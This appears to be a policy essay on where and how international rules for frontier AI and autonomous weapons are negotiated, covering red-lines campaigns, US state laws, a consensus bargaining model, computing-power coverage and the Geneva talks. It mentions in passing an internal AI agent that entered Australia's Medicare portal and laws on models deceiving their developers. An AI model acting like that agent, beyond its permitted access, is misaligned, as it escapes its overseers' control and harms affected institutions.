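Some campaigners have tried to set the agenda from outside. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Maria Ressa announced at the UN on 22 September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and to enforce those prohibitions. The campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) compares these limits to existing international agreements on biological weapons and human cloning.

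More than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations signed the petition. They included ten Nobel laureates, nine former heads of state or ministers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, also signed as an individual, which did not require anyone to decide whether Taiwan is a country.

The organizers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research center at the University of California, Berkeley. Their choice of a few firm prohibitions was practical, because governments that disagree about how to regulate AI in general may still agree that nobody should use it to make a pathogen. A prohibition such as "no loss of human control" is harder to write into law, because inspectors would need a test that shows when a system has violated it, preferably before it does any harm.

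By late November 2026, governments had not reached the binding agreement that the campaign wanted, but its ideas had gained influence. Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, had become co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel, and leaders were openly discussing loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face probably did more to prompt that discussion than any petition. The co-chairs' past support for red lines also gives the panel's critics another reason to ask for published declarations of interests, though a public opinion is different from a financial stake.

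Other groups ask national governments to act without waiting for the UN. In *Statement*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, urged every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, and to keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. He also wanted criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. A country with a large market could adopt much of this on its own, but one with a small market would have trouble enforcing it. Any country that closed its market could stop a company's development elsewhere only if the company needed its customers.

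The standard objection to all these groups is that nobody elected them. They also want different things. The Geneva coalitions gave a good deal of attention to gender, labor and the environmental impact of AI, while Aguirre concentrated on control and catastrophe. Neither can claim to speak for the whole public. That is a good reason not to give them votes, but a weak reason to deny them speaking time, because a government can judge an argument on its merits regardless of how many people its author represents.

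### State laws and federal pre-emption

Unlike the other actors here, California can already bind frontier developers by law. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are nearby. Within the United States, California therefore has much of the territorial power that makes a developer's home country important.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.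 New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

California's law would probably not have required a report about the Medicare intrusion. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The other categories cover stolen models that lead to injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers in ways that raise such a risk. Even if the law had required a report, it would have gone to California officials, with no duty to inform Australia.

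The federal government could override both state laws. Under the Constitution, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law, a principle lawyers call *pre-emption*. Congress has repeatedly considered using this power for AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding.

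An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs an act of Congress or a court ruling to override one. No federal statute appears to have displaced the California or New York law by the autumn of 2026. The administration's lawyers could argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states. They could also argue that state law conflicts with federal policy. Trump's June 2026 order gives that argument little support, because a company can voluntarily give federal officials early access to a model and still file a report with California.

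Supporters of pre-emption argue that a developer should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures, and that Californians should not set AI policy for voters in Ohio. Their case would be stronger if Congress replaced the state rules with national ones. Otherwise, pre-emption would remove some of the few binding safety duties on American frontier developers. Foreign governments also have an interest in the outcome, because anyone can read the information that California makes companies publish.

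### Agreements between US states and foreign governments

The US Constitution forbids states to enter into "any Treaty, Alliance, or Confederation" and requires them to get the consent of Congress for any "Agreement or Compact" with a foreign power. Courts have generally required consent only for arrangements that increase a state's power at the expense of federal authority, although the consent requirement, read literally, could cover almost any understanding between governments.

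California tested this limit with its climate policy. It linked its carbon market to Quebec's, so companies in one place could use emission permits from the other. The first Trump administration sued, arguing that the arrangement was an unlawful treaty or compact and interfered with foreign policy. A federal trial court rejected these claims in 2020. The government appealed but dropped the case after Joe Biden took office, so no higher court has ruled on it.

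California could use similar methods for AI. It could sign a non-binding memorandum with Australia on sharing research and test methods, or pass a reporting rule that matches an Australian one. Several states and foreign regions could adopt the same definition of an incident without taking on legal duties to one another. Sharing confidential incident reports directly would be harder. California's law names the federal government and other state agencies among those who may receive the reports, but not foreign governments, so the legislature might have to amend it first.

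The main objection is that a country needs one foreign policy. In 2003, the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it interfered with the president's diplomacy with European governments. The administration could make a similar claim about AI, given its rejection of international oversight and its talks with China. A memorandum under which California warned Australia about dangerous agents would be easier to defend than one that let Australia decide how Californian companies test agents.

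## How the choice of venue changes an agreement's scope and legitimacy

A memorandum between California and Australia would need only two signatures, so it could be quite specific. A text for all 193 UN members would have to suit governments that want very different things. In their study of AI institutions, Guey and colleagues write that a group of like-minded states accepts "a smaller membership as the price of cohesion", while an organization open to everyone accepts "normative thinness as the price of breadth". Members of the open organization share few principles and can agree on few rules.

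A small membership does not guarantee strict rules. Only 57 states and the EU negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty, and they still exempted defence and most research. How strict an agreement can be depends less on how many states negotiate it than on which states do and whether each can block it.

### A consensus negotiation among five states

Suppose five imaginary states are negotiating rules for frontier developers. They measure strictness on a scale from 0 to 10, and each step includes the ones below it:

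- **2:** Developers publish their safety policies.
- **4:** Governments tell one another about serious incidents.
- **6:** Outside experts test models before release.
- **8:** Inspectors may visit developers and data centers.
- **10:** An international body may stop a training run.

Each state accepts any text up to its own maximum and rejects anything stricter.

| State | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Large home state | 2 |
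| Second home state | 4 |
| Mid-sized state | 6 |
| Large market state | 8 |
| Small affected state | 10 |

If the five must agree by consensus, the lowest maximum sets the result:

strictness = min(2, 4, 6, 8, 10) = 2

Developers would only have to publish their safety policies. The other four states want stricter requirements, but their preferences don't change the result. Adding a sixth member could weaken the requirements or leave them unchanged, but could not strengthen them.

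Three of the five would support outside testing, so under majority voting the text could reach 6. But both home states would vote against it and could refuse to join. If they did, the stricter text would not apply to most frontier developers.

### What changes the result

The four more willing states could form a club without the large home state. The least willing of them would accept at most 4, so the four would agree to share incident reports. If the second home state were also left out, the rest could agree on outside testing, at 6. Each exclusion makes the agreement stricter but means it covers fewer developers.

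The large home state might accept incident reporting if unreleased models were exempt. All five parties could then agree on 4, but the text would not cover an internal agent like the one that entered Australia's Medicare portal.

Governments can also offer a side payment, such as money, technology or a concession on another subject. This makes the agreement stricter only if it goes to the state with the lowest maximum. If the others persuaded the large home state to accept 7, the agreement would rise only to 4, because the second home state would block anything stricter. Reaching 6 would require side payments to both home states.

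Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that an international agency certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This could be a strong incentive, because many steps in the AI supply chain depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

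Belfield acknowledges that his proposal depends on computing power continuing to drive progress in AI. It would also have the least effect on the United States, which, with its allies, controls much of the chip supply. If the United States had the lowest maximum, the incentive would work on almost everyone except the US government, which would need the most persuading.

A rival forum gives states another place to write rules if the talks fail. If the other four states can credibly threaten to use one, the large home state may concede more to keep its influence over the text. But the large home state could also set up its own forum with weaker rules and attract states that would otherwise have accepted stricter ones.

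The model leaves out, among other things, that governments rarely reveal their real maximums and can exaggerate their objections to win concessions. Some governments also have a minimum. Britain, for example, refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit's declaration partly because it thought the text did too little on national security. If the small state in the example rejected anything below 3, the five would have no agreement.

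### How much computing power an agreement covers

How much frontier AI an agreement covers depends more on which countries join than on how many do. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* quotes the UN scientific panel's estimate that in 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, China had 15 percent and the rest of the world had 10 percent. The panel also counted 59 notable AI models from American institutions that year, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else.

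The table assumes that every UN member joins unless the first column excludes it.

| Parties to the agreement | States | Computing power | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All UN members | 193 | 100% | 100% |
| All except the United States | 192 | 25% | 45% |
| All except the United States and China | 191 | 10% | 12% |
| The United States and China alone | 2 | 90% | 88% |

These figures are slightly too high for the larger groups, because some of the remaining computing power may be in Taiwan, which is not a UN member. An agreement between two governments could cover nine times as much computing power as the other 191 UN members have combined. But those 191 would have had no say in it and might reasonably refuse to treat it as a global standard.

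Existing agreements fit the same pattern. The WAICO agreement's 38 signatories include China but not the United States, so they account for between 15 and 25 percent. The Council of Europe's treaty has one party, the EU, which can account for at most 10 percent.

Coverage also changes how the five-state example looks. Suppose the two home states have the American and Chinese shares and the other three states hold the remaining 10 percent. A crude score multiplies strictness by coverage:

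- all five states: 2 × 100 = 200
- without the large home state: 4 × 25 = 100
- without either home state: 6 × 10 = 60

The weak agreement scores best, and it would stay ahead of the four-state club as long as the large home state accepted anything above 1. But the score assumes that a little strictness does a little good. If rules prevented accidents only once they included outside testing, the agreement among all five would be worth nothing and only the smallest club would be useful. Much of the disagreement between supporters of universal bodies and supporters of clubs is about whether weak rules help at all. States can also join a weak agreement with everyone and a stricter one with a smaller group.

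### Why location is an imperfect measure

UN News (2026) describes the United States as "possessing" about three-quarters of the computing power, but the panel wrote that the power is "located in" the country. An American company's data center in Malaysia therefore counts toward the rest of the world, although the United States can regulate the company. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. Counting by location therefore understates the reach of the United States and China.

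Counting computing power by its location can assign a developer to the wrong government. If a French company trained a model in Texas, the computing power would count as American. A Chinese company can rent chips in Southeast Asia, a practice that Washington's export rule of November 2026 is meant to stop.

The panel's estimate leaves out undisclosed clusters and measures capacity, which companies use for many purposes besides training frontier models. The count of notable models better reflects who controls developers, because it assigns models by where the institution is based. Using this count raises the coverage of an agreement without the United States from 25 to 45 percent. But it gives a minor model the same weight as the most capable one.

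Neither measure captures the influence that a government such as the EU has through the size of its market, even though it has little of the computing power. An agreement among large markets could affect far more frontier AI than the table suggests, but only the models that companies want to sell there.

### One central body or several

A central body would put everyone under the same rules. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralized and fragmented governance in a 2020 paper that drew on the history of other international regimes. They thought a central body would have more political power and use resources more efficiently. A small foreign ministry can send someone to one organization, but it can hardly follow dozens. A well-designed central body could also coordinate policy and discourage forum shopping.

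A large institution, however, can be slow and difficult to reform. As in the five-state example, the concessions needed to bring everyone in would also weaken its rules. Several smaller bodies can try different approaches, and if one becomes deadlocked, governments can continue in another. Cihon and his colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

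"Contested Multilateralism," a 2014 paper by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane, explains why central institutions attract rivals. Dissatisfied states complain inside an institution while threatening to leave it or build an alternative. These threats can force the institution to change even if no state leaves. The paper does not show that the resulting rules are better.

Natorski cites Maas and Villalobos's survey of 47 proposals for international AI institutions, with functions ranging from scientific assessment to emergency response.

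The most systematic evidence on existing bodies comes from a 2025 study by Geith and colleagues, who coded more than 100 institutions. As Guey and colleagues summarize it, the study found that the institutions have no hierarchy, are concentrated in Europe and differ only weakly in what they do. This overlap weakens the argument that having several bodies lets each one specialize. If many do similar work, governments pay for the duplication without much division of labor. The concentration in Europe also makes it harder for poorer countries to take part.

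Geith and colleagues describe the field's structure, so their findings cannot show whether a single body would have produced stricter rules. Their data also end before the newest bodies appeared. Two earlier disputes, over cyber norms and landmines, give a better idea of what happens when governments open a second forum.

### The rival UN groups on cyber norms

In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms for states' behavior in cyberspace, including that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure. The next group ended in 2017 without an agreed report, mainly because its members disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations.

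The General Assembly then created two groups in December 2018. Russia sponsored an open-ended working group for all UN members, which the Assembly approved by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. The United States sponsored another expert group, limited to 25 members, which passed by 138 votes to 12, with 16 abstentions. Since the UN has 193 members, at least 64 governments must have voted for both.

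Every major power took part in both groups. The United States joined the open group after voting against its creation, and Russia had an expert in the smaller expert group. The open group adopted its report in March 2021, and the expert group adopted its own in May. Both reports endorsed the existing norms. The experts said a little more about the laws of war, but Russia did not get the binding treaty it wanted from either group.

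Later that year, the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports. The Assembly did not renew the expert group, and the work continued in a single open group. In July 2025 that group agreed to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, where Russia now wants to discuss AI-assisted cyberattacks.

The five-state example helps to explain why competition between the two groups did not produce stricter rules. Both worked by consensus and included the same powerful governments, so the strictest rules that every government would accept barely changed. The main benefit was wider acceptance, because only 20 experts had negotiated the original norms, whereas every UN member could take part in the open group that endorsed them. The open group's successor also set up a global directory of national contact points for cyber incidents in 2024, which gives small countries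 something closer to an incident channel than the United States and China have offered them for AI.

Compliance has been poor where it mattered most. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, an attack on the Viasat satellite network cut off internet users in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU attributed the attack to Russia, which had supported the norms. The norms are voluntary, and neither group had a way to investigate or penalize a violation.

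### The landmine treaty

Opponents of antipersonnel landmines changed both the membership and the voting rule. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which governments negotiated under the UN in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus. In 1995 they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons. A year later they tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them.

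Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo that September, under rules that let a two-thirds majority decide. The United States asked for an exemption for the Korean peninsula and a delay before some duties applied. The others refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks.

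In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty. It forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, and it allows no reservations, so no state can exclude a provision when it joins. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, the United States and both Koreas stayed out.

The treaty's parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, although some missed their deadlines for destroying stocks and many needed extra time to clear mined land. The treaty also had some effect on the United States. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) notes that the country never ratified it but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. That restraint weakened in 2024, when the United States agreed to supply antipersonnel mines to Ukraine.

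Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa Convention banning anti-personnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations under the treaty, but several other parties said the treaty does not permit this during a war.

A new forum produced a much stricter rule and a great deal of disarmament, but countries whose most dangerous neighbor had never accepted the rule found it hard to keep. The same could happen to a group that limited frontier AI. Its members might observe the limits for years and then leave once they thought an outsider's unrestricted models threatened them.

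### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The same convention is now the main forum for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Many of these weapons do not use frontier models, but the talks still matter for AI governance because the UN's scientific panel, the Council of Europe's treaty and WAICO all leave military AI to other forums.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014. Most governments at the 2021 review conference wanted to start negotiating a treaty, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) mainly blames Russia, the United States, India and Israel for blocking this. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days of meetings in 2022.

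An expert group finished three more years of work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that certain states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final report keeps the principle of human control, but it lacks several parts of the earlier text:

- references to the design and development of the weapons
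- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- ethical considerations
- international law other than the law of armed conflict

The last restriction could exclude human rights law, which would matter if police used such weapons. The first restriction resembles the research exemption in the Council of Europe's treaty, because both focus on what happens after a system is ready for use.

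By then, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, or about 55 percent of its 128 parties. That would be enough to win a majority vote, but the parties don't make decisions by majority.

### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met again in Geneva on 16 November for a five-day conference, the first of its kind since 2021. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines.

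The first dispute was over who could take part. Russia objected to observers taking part, including the EU and civil society groups, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, and delegates had to continue informally. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The informal talks also shut out several states that had not joined the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president in protest, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*.

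*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed mandate changed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but CNA's account of the outcome matches his.

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
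| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| About 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

This is very close to the five-state example. A clear majority had supported the first version, but the final one was the strongest that Russia would accept. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to "negotiations" of any kind. The other delegates could not tell whether this was Russia's real limit or a bargaining position. They accepted the weak text to keep the process going rather than go home without a mandate.

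Diplomats quoted by Antena 3, which relays reporting by The Guardian, accused Russia of obstructing the talks in bad faith but said American delegates had looked for a compromise. Accounts differ on France and Germany. WGCU includes them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while Antena 3 lists them among the opponents of a new binding law. According to Head Topics, France was promoting a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, which might explain why reports place it on different sides.

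The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, said governments had missed an opportunity. The group's task has advanced somewhat since 2021, from "possible measures" to "an instrument", but any party can still block the instrument in 2028.

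### The argument for moving to another forum

Campaigners have wanted for years to move the talks on autonomous weapons out of Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2022) recommended either independent talks, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, or a process through the UN General Assembly, which launched negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban treaty. After the November conference, Max Tegmark urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026).

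The General Assembly has the advantages of including countries that have not joined the weapons convention and giving no government a veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), 164 states supported the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, when the convention had only 126 parties. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) reports that a second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Officials from 96 countries attended the resulting meeting in New York in May 2025.

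In October 2026, a committee of the Assembly approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument, according to Anews. That is more than twice the 76 states that Human Rights Watch had counted in September, but the two figures measure different things. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for a resolution, and some of the 163 might never join a treaty that restricted their own armies.

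Supporters of staying in Geneva point out that the main military powers negotiate there. A treaty that Russia and the United States rejected would not restrict many of the most advanced weapons. The landmine precedent is also less encouraging than campaigners suggest, because landmines were an old weapon that many armies could do without, whereas armies investing in autonomy expect it to be decisive. Limits on autonomy would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines, which inspectors can count in a warehouse, because a software update might turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

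China's position makes the choice of venue harder to judge. Antena 3 lists China among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, so a treaty negotiated elsewhere might include one of the two leading AI powers. But China took that position in a forum where it could veto the text. In 2021, Human Rights Watch reported that China favored banning only the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave China free to develop them.

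The new mandate may discourage governments from leaving the Geneva talks. Stop Killer Robots argued in 2023 that supporters of a long mandate in Geneva hoped it would keep work from developing in the General Assembly. Governments that oppose binding rules can now tell the others to wait until 2028. Those that want a treaty sooner will have to persuade their partners to start a second negotiation before the first has finished.
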